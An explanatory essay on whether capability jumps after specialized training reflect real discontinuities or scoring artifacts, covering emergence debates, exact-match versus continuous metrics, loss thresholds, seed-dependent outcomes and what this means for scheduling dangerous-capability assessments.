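# Are Gains from Specialized Training Off-Trend, or Artifacts of the Metric?

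## What would make a gain from specialized training off-trend?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, first learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of web pages, books and code. After this stage, called pretraining, later stages teach them to follow instructions and work through problems. Models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and more training compute (the arithmetic operations used) have tended to do better on tests. The improvement has been steady enough that researchers extend trend lines from past results to estimate how the next model will perform.

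Specialized training is any training aimed at one domain, such as mathematics, code, cybersecurity or biology. It can raise a model's scores in that domain far above the trend line. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Minerva, a version of Google's general model PaLM with further training on mathematical text, scored 33.6% on a benchmark of school mathematics problems, compared with PaLM's 8.8%. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are breaks in AI progress or artifacts of how people plot it. The answer matters to anyone who tests models for dangerous abilities only occasionally, because they need to know how far an ability can move between tests.

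### How developers specialize a model

Developers can specialize a model as early as pretraining by raising the share of domain text from the start (domain-heavy pretraining). Continued pretraining takes a finished general model and resumes next-token prediction on domain text, which is how Minerva was trained. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of worked examples, such as additions with every intermediate step written out. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This works well in mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer.

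Developers combine these methods. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) filtered 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from a public web crawl, trained a model on it, and added reinforcement learning. Even before the reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the 540-billion-parameter Minerva. The paper also found that training on code before mathematics improved the model's mathematical performance, so domains are not sharply separated.

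### Why the trend matters for safety tests

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one design in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it, and assessors compare the two groups' success rates. Some developers have published safety frameworks that list in advance the capabilities they would consider too risky to accept without sufficient safeguards. These frameworks link assessment results to decisions about developing or releasing a model.

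Trials with human participants are slow, and a model in training changes every day, so developers run full assessments at intervals. The assessment interval is the time, compute or training that a developer allows between two full assessments. The safety margin is the distance between the model's measured ability and the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary. This margin has to cover whatever the model may gain before the next assessment, and developers usually estimate that gain by extending a trend.

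### Three choices behind every trend

A trend is a line fitted to the results of earlier models. Fitting it requires choosing a score, a horizontal axis and a set of models. A gain is off-trend when the new result lies above the line by more than measurement error and the usual scatter of models around the line. Whether a gain is off-trend therefore depends on which line was fitted.

Forecasters make these choices in different ways. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then use it to predict the benchmark score.

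The choice of score alone can make a leap appear or vanish. One possible score is the loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Lower is better. Another is an ability index, a single number per model inferred statistically from its results on many benchmarks of differing difficulty. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The figures below are for four models from its competitor OpenAI and come from a summary of Kaplan's article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

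| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four models, and o1's is no better than GPT-4o's. Yet o1 scores 15.5 points above GPT-4o on the index, and o3 scores highest. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss but index values of 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) noted that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that nearly all the progress in that period came from training after pretraining.

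The horizontal axis is usually release date, total compute or domain compute, which is the training computation spent on material from one domain. Suppose a model has used 10^24 operations in pretraining, 1% of them on mathematics, and its developer adds 10^23 operations of training on mathematics alone. Total compute grows by a tenth, while mathematics compute grows elevenfold. If the model's mathematics score then doubles, the gain looks surprisingly large when plotted against total compute but may look ordinary when plotted against mathematics compute.

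Even without specialized training, whether a model looks off-trend can depend on whether scale is measured by parameters or by compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the scale at which various models first beat random guessing. On large parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, two DeepMind models did so at the same training compute, about 5 × 10^23 operations, though Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla had 70 billion. Chinchilla therefore looks far ahead of Gopher when the results are plotted by parameter count, but not when they are plotted by compute.

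Some researchers use effective compute, which is how much compute an older method would have needed for the same result. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public data and each year's published training recipe, from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, the newer data was worth 12.0 times as much compute and the newer recipes 3.7 times. Effective compute is a sensible way to express the benefit of better data, but a poor way to find out whether a gain was surprising, because it is calculated from the result itself. A model that does unexpectedly well is assigned a higher effective compute, which puts it back on the trend line.

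The choice of models gets the least attention of the three. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a 90% acceleration in the best score on the group's ability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, starting in April 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread still running in 2026, splits that record by company and finds the 2024 break only in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. So whether the index shows one industry-wide acceleration or separate ones at two companies depends on whose models are included in the fit.

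Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. A single loss trend across both companies would be meaningless without a correction for this.

A cybersecurity case from 2026 shows how much the answer can depend on such details. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend line for models since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The whole interval lies above zero, so the gain is off-trend by this index and trend line. Sceptics had seen hardly any gap between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of their comparisons used an earlier checkpoint (a version of the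 model saved before its release), and others used benchmarks on which both models were close to the maximum score.

### Emergence, and four claims inside it

The dispute over sudden jumps in performance began with general models as they grew larger, and only later extended to specialized ones. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability directly by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a plot, performance stays near random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

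That definition compares models of different sizes. Specialized training can leave a model's size unchanged, so a leap like Minerva's falls outside the definition as written, even if it looks the same on a chart. Wei and colleagues do say that better data may bring out an ability at a smaller scale. They cite 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. Du and colleagues later proposed a definition that uses pretraining loss instead of size, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes that definition. The loss-based definition suits specialized training somewhat better, provided the loss is measured on text from the domain.

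Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell apply a stricter test, which requires evidence from inside the model. They argue that no accuracy curve can settle whether an ability is emergent, because emergence requires a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) summarizes and largely adopts this position. The position may be right scientifically, but a safety tester has to worry about a sudden rise in dangerous ability whether or not it counts as emergent.

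The term "off-trend" tends to combine four claims that are more useful to a tester when separated: that the gain is steep, that it is discontinuous, that nobody predicted it, and that it came quickly in calendar time.

A gain is steep when the score rises a lot for a modest move along the horizontal axis. Berti and colleagues cite figures in which models of 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. This gain is steep, but the figures don't show whether it is discontinuous. If it were, no model would score in the middle, however many sizes one trained, and here the last step multiplies the size by more than thirteen with nothing in between. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, grants that the curve might turn out smooth if models of every size existed, but PaLM came only in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Wei replies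 that, with or without a gap, the rise can't be predicted from the flat part of the curve.

This reply is about prediction, which depends on the forecaster's methods as much as on the model. According to Wei, researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but other behaviours can't be predicted even from models with half the compute. GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. PaLM later passed with the same general kind of architecture and roughly eight times the compute. Forecasting loss well is not enough to predict which capabilities will appear. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a shared measure for the industry. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,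 expects new transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but admits to not knowing which ones.

A gain can also be off-trend in calendar time, if it comes faster than earlier gains did. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw offers a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then two years of research came to fruition at once. gw treats this as the default hypothesis but does not insist that it is true. If it is, progress that speeds up sharply when plotted by date could look gradual when plotted against research effort or compute.

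A smooth curve can still be unsafe. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives the example of an athlete learning to jump a 1-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows gradually with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short stretch of training. A danger level is like that hurdle. Suppose a model is assessed every six months, and the latest assessment puts it 10 points below the danger level on some index. If it gains 12 points a year, it will still be 4 points below the level at the next assessment. If specialized training doubles the pace to 24 points a year, the model's progress is still linear, but it crosses the level after five months, a month before the next assessment.

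### Three readings of a leap

When a model scores well above the trend after specialized training, the jump may be an artifact of the metric. Accuracy gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so steady improvement may not show up until it is almost complete. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this explanation prominent by calling emergent abilities a mirage. If it is right, the probability that weaker models assign to the correct answer should already be rising while their accuracy is still flat, and a line through those probabilities should continue to the specialized model without a break.

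Another explanation is that the jump in score is real, but looks off-trend because the model has trained on the domain far more than its total compute suggests. Plotted against domain compute, or against its loss on text from the domain, its score should fit the same trend as other models' scores. For this to be true, two models with the same domain loss would have to do equally well on the domain's tasks, however they reached that loss. A tester who accepted this explanation would schedule assessments based more on the amount of domain training than on the calendar.

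The remaining possibility is a real discontinuity, a jump that remains after both corrections. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Anthropic researcher Alex Tamkin said that the literature still contains jumps under continuous metrics, which give credit for partial improvement. A better metric can also account for part of a jump and domain compute for another part, with a smaller jump left over. Safety testers can't predict that remaining jump from smaller or less specialized models, so the margin has to be wide enough to cover all of it.

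## How can steady improvement look like a leap?

A language model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model grows, even on tasks where its score leaps. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the leap can come from how researchers turn a model's outputs into a score. The argument is about models of increasing size, but it also applies to specialized training, with one complication.

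### From smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to model size. In the paper's illustration, the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative number. Each tenfold increase in N therefore multiplies the loss by the same fraction. The loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability of the correct token, so p equals exp(−loss) and rises gradually towards 1 as the loss falls towards 0.

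Now suppose a benchmark asks for an answer of L tokens and counts it as right only if every token is right. If each token has the same chance p of being right, whatever happens to the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For L = 20 this gives:

| Chance p of each token being right | Loss per token | Chance that all 20 tokens are right | Answer length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
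| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1% | about 3 tokens |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% | about 7 tokens |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% | about 14 tokens |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 67% | about 34 tokens |

From the top row to the bottom, p rises by less than a quarter while the success rate rises almost sixtyfold. Weaker models, with p between 0.5 and 0.7, succeed less than 0.1% of the time. A chart of accuracy therefore stays flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply, although the loss falls steadily throughout.

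Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) extend the formula to training compute in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Accuracy follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A longer answer moves this curve to the right without making it steeper, because the steepness depends on how fast the loss falls. They estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, going from 1% to 36% in the table would take more than 10,000 times the compute, and few people would call that a leap. Loss on a particular task may fall faster than this estimate implies. Still, under p^L, accuracy appears to jump only if the loss falls quickly or there are few models in between.

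Small test sets make the flat stretch look flatter than it is. A model with p = 0.70 gets a 20-token answer right 0.08% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 92% chance of scoring zero, which would make it look no better than a model with p = 0.50. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo treat small test sets as a secondary cause of apparent emergence, along with having too few large models to show the gradual rise.

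### Testing the explanation

The paper first tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, then available in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. Their accuracy showed the familiar leap when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to get the right answer, and the improvement became gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L implies.

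Berti and colleagues dispute these charts. They find the edit-distance curves irregular and note that the paper gives no statistical test of how well its formula fits. They also object that the accuracy chart for the larger test set has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 1% to 10% takes up as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. They are right that the gain is steep, but p^L predicts a steep gain, and we again can't tell whether the gain is discontinuous because of the gap in GPT-3's sizes.

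For models that outsiders couldn't query, the paper used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If the leaps reflected real changes in the models, they should appear under most reasonable metrics, but they appeared under at most 5 of the collection's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, they appeared under 4. More than 92% of those cases used either exact string match or a multiple-choice grade that counts only whether the model's top choice is correct. Part of this concentration may reflect how many tasks use those two metrics.

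The count of 5 comes from an "emergence score", which divides the range of a model family's results by the typical difference in results between neighbouring sizes. Berti and colleagues consider the paper's cut-off of 100 far too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 and a typical difference of 10, so their emergence score is only 8.5. A lower cut-off would admit more cases but wouldn't change Wei's hand-annotated list, which points to much the same metrics.

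The paper also rescored some of the LaMDA models' results with the Brier score, and the leaps disappeared. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a model gave and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The evidence from this rescoring is thin, because it covers only three tasks, and Berti and colleagues observe that one of them showed no leap under the original metric either.

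Finally, the researchers tried to create leaps in image models, where they knew of no reported leaps. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters did the same when success required classifying several images correctly in a row. These experiments prove that a metric can produce a leap by itself, but not that metrics produced the leaps in language models, and the paper explicitly leaves open that language models may have emergent abilities.

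### Training on one domain

A model's p varies by domain. It may predict news articles well and proofs badly, and specialized training raises p mainly in the domain it targets. If training on code raises p on programming answers from 0.90 to 0.98, the success rate on 20-token answers rises from 12% to 67%, while the model's loss on general text may hardly change. Someone who tracks only general loss and coding accuracy would then see accuracy leap without a matching improvement in loss.

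*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The researchers trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code alone and the other on a mixture of code and general text. On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, the largest code-only model had a success rate of 6.0% and the largest mixed-data model 4.3%. The trend across the smaller mixed-data models predicted about 4.4% at that size. A forecaster who had seen only those smaller models would have called the code-only model's 6.0% off-trend, even though the code-only series also improved smoothly.

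A better metric may shrink a specialized gain without removing it. Under p^L, the negative logarithm of the success rate equals L times the loss per token. For Minerva to raise the score on school mathematics from PaLM's 8.8% to 33.6%, its loss per token would have to be about 2.2 times lower than PaLM's, whatever the length of the solutions. At 90 times the compute per halving of the loss, general scaling would need well over 100 times PaLM's compute to match that. This calculation is rough, since real problems differ in difficulty and have more than one correct solution, but it suggests that the metric accounts for only part of Minerva's leap. The rest depends on why the loss fell so far, which is a question about the horizontal axis.

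### Straightening a curve is not predicting it

Anyone who has seen all of a rising curve can make it look smooth with the right transformation, and a researcher who tries enough scores will find one without a leap. But safety testers need to predict how the next model will perform before it exists. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Rescoring old outputs cannot establish that claim, because it is about forecasting.

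OpenAI had already made one such forecast. According to its 2023 report on GPT-4, it predicted the model's pass rate (the share of attempts that solve a problem) on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It worked with the logarithm of the pass rate, which is a natural choice given p^L, because if the loss falls as a power of compute, so does the negative logarithm of the pass rate. The prediction succeeded, but as Hu and colleagues point out, OpenAI didn't disclose its full method and acknowledged that it still couldn't predict some abilities.

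Hu and colleagues published a similar forecast. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers from a model until one passes, for up to about 100,000 attempts, so it can measure success rates near 1 in 100,000 that an ordinary test would record as zero. They used the smaller models' results, along with the loss on reference answers, to fit a curve for each HumanEval problem. They predicted a success rate of 5.987% for the largest code-only model, which scored 5.990%, and 4.40% for the mixed-data model, which scored 4.28%.

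Their method did less well on a set of eight tasks that require models to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of these, performance rose smoothly but faster and faster, so the standard law fitted to small models would have underestimated how well large models perform. Hu and colleagues also prove that chains of reasoning steps can't explain this acceleration. If every step follows the standard law, the easy steps improve first and the hardest step eventually limits the whole chain, so progress slows relative to the law.

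Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues narrowed the claim further in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). They applied a GPT-4-style law to mathematics problems, using checkpoints from eight sizes of the open Pythia models. They held out the result of the model trained with the most compute and tried to predict it from models trained with less. On grade-school problems, the predictions became reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. When they predicted from the probability the models assigned to a reference solution instead, the fitted curve stayed stable across about five orders of magnitude, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall. On harder competition problems, that curve was stable across only about two orders of magnitude.

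The way multiple-choice tests are scored can also make performance harder to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions through each step of scoring. On one science benchmark, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options, the correlation was that high for only about 40%. A forecaster also has to know how probability shifts among the wrong options. The Brier score, which smoothed out LaMDA's leaps in 2023, does not help with that, so it is insufficient for prediction.

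A fair way to choose a smooth score is to select it on some tasks and test it on others. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, did this with 18 reasoning models and six difficult benchmarks. They computed 80 statistics from the probabilities each model assigned to tokens in expert solutions, such as how often the model's most likely token matched the expert's next one. They learned a combination of these statistics on four benchmarks and used it to rank the models on the other two. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real ones, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text and 0.33 for an existing method based on weighted loss over expert solutions. Loss was a poor guide to which of two differently trained models is more capable, as it was with GPT-4.5 and o1.

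### Users and attackers need whole answers

Wei objects that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues show how edit distance can mislead with the example of 2724, which is one token away from the correct sum, 9724, but 7,000 too low. The objection applies to dangerous abilities too. An attack program with one fatal error may be useless to the attacker. Fogelson and colleagues note that some dangerous capabilities may do most of their harm once a model crosses a fixed threshold, for example when it can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon.

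All of this is consistent with p^L. A model with p = 0.80 succeeds about 1% of the time on 20-token answers, while a model with p = 0.98 succeeds about 67% of the time. The change in usefulness is as abrupt as the accuracy chart suggests. Smoother scores are valuable because they might give advance warning, and Wei agrees that a smooth score would be very significant if it could predict the exact-match score. Safety testers can use whole-task success to set the danger level and a smoother score to estimate how close a model is to it. They should also allow for retries, since an attacker with a 1% success rate and 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

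### Errors come in clusters

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede that tokens are not independent, but argue that the approximation still reproduces the shape of the published leaps. The error can be large, however. Suppose a model is certain of every token on half the questions and has p = 0.80 on the other half. Its average p is 0.90, for which the formula gives a success rate of 12%. Its actual success rate is about 51%, because all its mistakes fall on the hard questions. When mistakes cluster like this, accuracy climbs more gradually, so a sharp leap on a benchmark of very mixed difficulty is harder to attribute to the metric.

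An average over many tokens can also hide a real jump. A 1,000-token solution might depend on one decisive step. If the model's probability of taking that step rises from 1% to 90%, its chance of completing the solution becomes 90 times as high, while the average loss per token falls by only 0.0045. A smooth decline in average loss is therefore weak evidence that every underlying skill improved smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, since sharp transitions also occur in continuous metrics and in the loss on single examples.

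### Tasks with many correct routes

Computing a log-likelihood requires a particular text to score, such as the one right answer to a simple arithmetic problem. But an agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, may have thousands of ways to succeed. Hu and colleagues point out that the probability of one solution does not give the success rate when others would also work.

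Suppose an agent can break into a test network by 1,000 different routes and takes each with probability 0.0005. It succeeds half the time, but follows the route in the testers' reference solution only once in 2,000 attempts on average. Further training might then teach it to take another successful route 90% of the time. Its success rate would rise to at least 90% while the probability of the reference route fell. A tester who relied on the reference solution's log-likelihood would conclude that the agent had got worse.

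Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that reference solutions helped predict success on the mathematics problems they studied. But they acknowledge that the reason isn't obvious, since the problems probably have many valid solutions. They also leave open whether the relationship would hold under heavy optimization.

Testers can avoid reference solutions by running the agent repeatedly and counting successes. If it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, this is feasible for short programs but impractical for tasks that last hours. Testers can instead split the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one, and combine the success rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a test by Phuong and colleagues of two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone, and the method put the upper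 limit on their chance of completing the task below 1 in 2,700.

That low figure depends on treating the milestones as independent. By the same kind of calculation, forty failures at the whole task would rule out only success rates above about 9%. If all four milestones depend on one missing skill, a model that acquires it could pass them all at once. The prepared states may also differ from those an agent would reach on its own. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task, and in a dangerous-capability assessment that error would make a model look safer than it is.

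## Which jumps survive a continuous metric?

If a threshold metric creates a jump, a continuous metric should remove it. Some tasks still show an abrupt change under a continuous metric, though not always a jump. In the largest experiment, performance stays flat and then climbs steadily. In smaller experiments, each training run either acquires a skill or largely fails to.

### A turning point in the loss

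Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted the scores against pretraining loss, the checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curves. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large model trained briefly if their loss was the same.

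On eight of the benchmarks, which cover trivia, common sense, pronouns and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

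Accuracy on a multiple-choice question is a threshold metric, so the researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Accuracy and both continuous metrics began to improve on chance at about the same loss.

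The Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. In these benchmarks, every question has four options, and each letter is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A 100% scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Spreading the probability evenly halves the score (lower is better), but neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment, the Brier score fell before the loss reached 2.2, but until then it was no better than the 0.75 from uniform guessing.

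Du and colleagues use this point to challenge Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, whose Brier scores for LaMDA showed no jump. They suspect that those charts divide each score by the number of options. If so, the smooth curves hide the fact that only the largest model did better than guessing. This is a guess about how the charts were drawn, but it fits the unusually low values for the smallest model.

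The log-likelihood of the right answer can mislead in a similar way. Xia and colleagues found that it improved smoothly on almost every BIG-Bench task, but the wrong options also became more probable, and the gap between right and wrong answers opened only at the end of training. A model that has learned what answers to chemistry questions look like will assign higher probability to all four options long before it can pick the right one. A smooth rise in the right answer's probability therefore does not show that the ability to pick it grew smoothly.

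A threshold in loss is different from a threshold in model size. For a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues use the scaling law

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that even an enormous model would have, and N₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability appears below a loss of η, the smallest model that can have it has N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. More training text lowers the loss at every size, so this minimum size shrinks while η stays the same. Models with 1.5 billion parameters stayed near guessing on the four hard benchmarks when they had trained on 375 billion tokens or fewer. The model of the same size that trained on 3 trillion tokens began to improve once its loss fell below 2.2. A claim that an ability appears at a certain number of parameters therefore holds only for a given amount of training data.

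The result supports the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable, but not the claim that they appear discontinuously, because the scores climb gradually after the turning point. A forecaster who had only the checkpoints with a loss above 2.2 could not have worked out from their scores where the climb would start, which is what Wei argued about the flat part of the curve.

The continuous scores cover only the two multiple-choice exams. Du and colleagues graded GSM8K by exact match alone, so the metric may explain the turning point there. The figure of 2.2 also comes from one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and one collection of text, and they acknowledge that losses on different collections are not directly comparable. They never changed the collection, so their experiment can't show whether specialized training would move the turning point.

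### One recipe, two outcomes

Du and colleagues trained their three main models once each, which leaves open how much depends on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. For one task, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models performing well on the longer numbers and others performing badly.

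The researchers had graded the additions by exact match, so they checked the two clusters with a continuous error score and found that both remained. For each addition, this score takes the highest loss on any token of the answer, then averages these losses over all the additions. The highest loss exposes a single bad digit that an average over the answer's tokens would hide, and it still changes gradually as the model's probabilities change.

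Clusters also appeared in a real language model. The researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then continued its training on news articles mixed with MMLU training questions, using 80 seeds. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of models scored near 0% on MMLU and another scored 25% or more. The loss on MMLU answers also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text had one smooth peak, so it did not reveal the difference between the models.

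Such clusters can mislead. Suppose, for example, that a failed run scores 5%, a successful run scores 95%, and larger models succeed more often.

| Relative model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | Scores of a developer who trains one model per size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 8 | 70% | 68% | 95% |
| 16 | 90% | 86% | 95% |

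The average score across seeds rises smoothly, although no model scores near 50%. The developer sees a leap between sizes 4 and 8, but with other seeds it could have come earlier or later. In Zhao and colleagues' addition models, the most common score likewise leapt at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

One change was abrupt even across the whole population of models. The smallest models all failed, then a cluster of successful ones appeared at three layers or, in another series, at two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded. In a similar task that involved counting, single-layer models failed on long sequences however wide they were, even though they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity that the skill requires.

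A forecaster who trains one small model and sees it fail therefore learns little about whether models of that size can succeed. If one run in ten succeeds, a 90% chance of seeing at least one success requires 22 runs. That is affordable for toy models but not for large ones, so nobody knows how often full-scale training runs would split this way. Making the models larger removed the split in some tasks but not in others. With the same 10% of questions, all the Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above the guessing level. In the counting task, the cluster of failures disappeared at the largest sizes, but in the addition task, some of the largest models still failed.

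### Sudden learning in very small models

Researchers can more easily find out why a skill appears suddenly if they have designed everything the model has to learn. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. A grammar determines the order of words, and the classes determine which properties an entity can have, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. A small GPT-style model learned to write valid sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences around given words.

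The model learned in stages. After about 100 training steps it could write grammatical sentences. At around 1,000 steps, its ability to match subjects and objects with suitable verbs rose from almost nothing to perfect, just as its loss dropped. Its scores for unscrambling and for building sentences jumped shortly afterwards. Much later, after a long plateau, its knowledge of which descriptions suit which entities began to grow. Exact-match grading can't explain the drops in loss. The total loss dropped less sharply than the losses on individual tasks, probably because it averages over them.

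Lubana and colleagues explain the last stage with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join up into a network. Here, an entity and a property are linked if they occur together in the training data. When there are few links, they form many small clusters. Once the number of links passes roughly √(E × K), where E is the number of entities and K the number of properties, a large share of the clusters merge into one. The model can then infer that a property suits an entity even if the pair never appeared in training. By this formula, a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties reaches that point with only about 400 of its 162,000 possible pairs.

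The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties while keeping the number of entities fixed will double the training needed to reach the transition. The experiments matched this for the model's knowledge of descriptions. For unscrambling, however, the delay grew as K^1.5, where K is the number of properties, so quadrupling K would make the delay eight times as long. The exponent rose to nearly 2 when the researchers doubled the number of entities, and they can't yet explain this.

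Lubana and colleagues could predict the timing of a sudden gain because they knew the structure of the language. No one has a comparable account of what a model must learn to do mathematics or virology. They call their task a toy and suggest looking for similar structures in open models such as Pythia.

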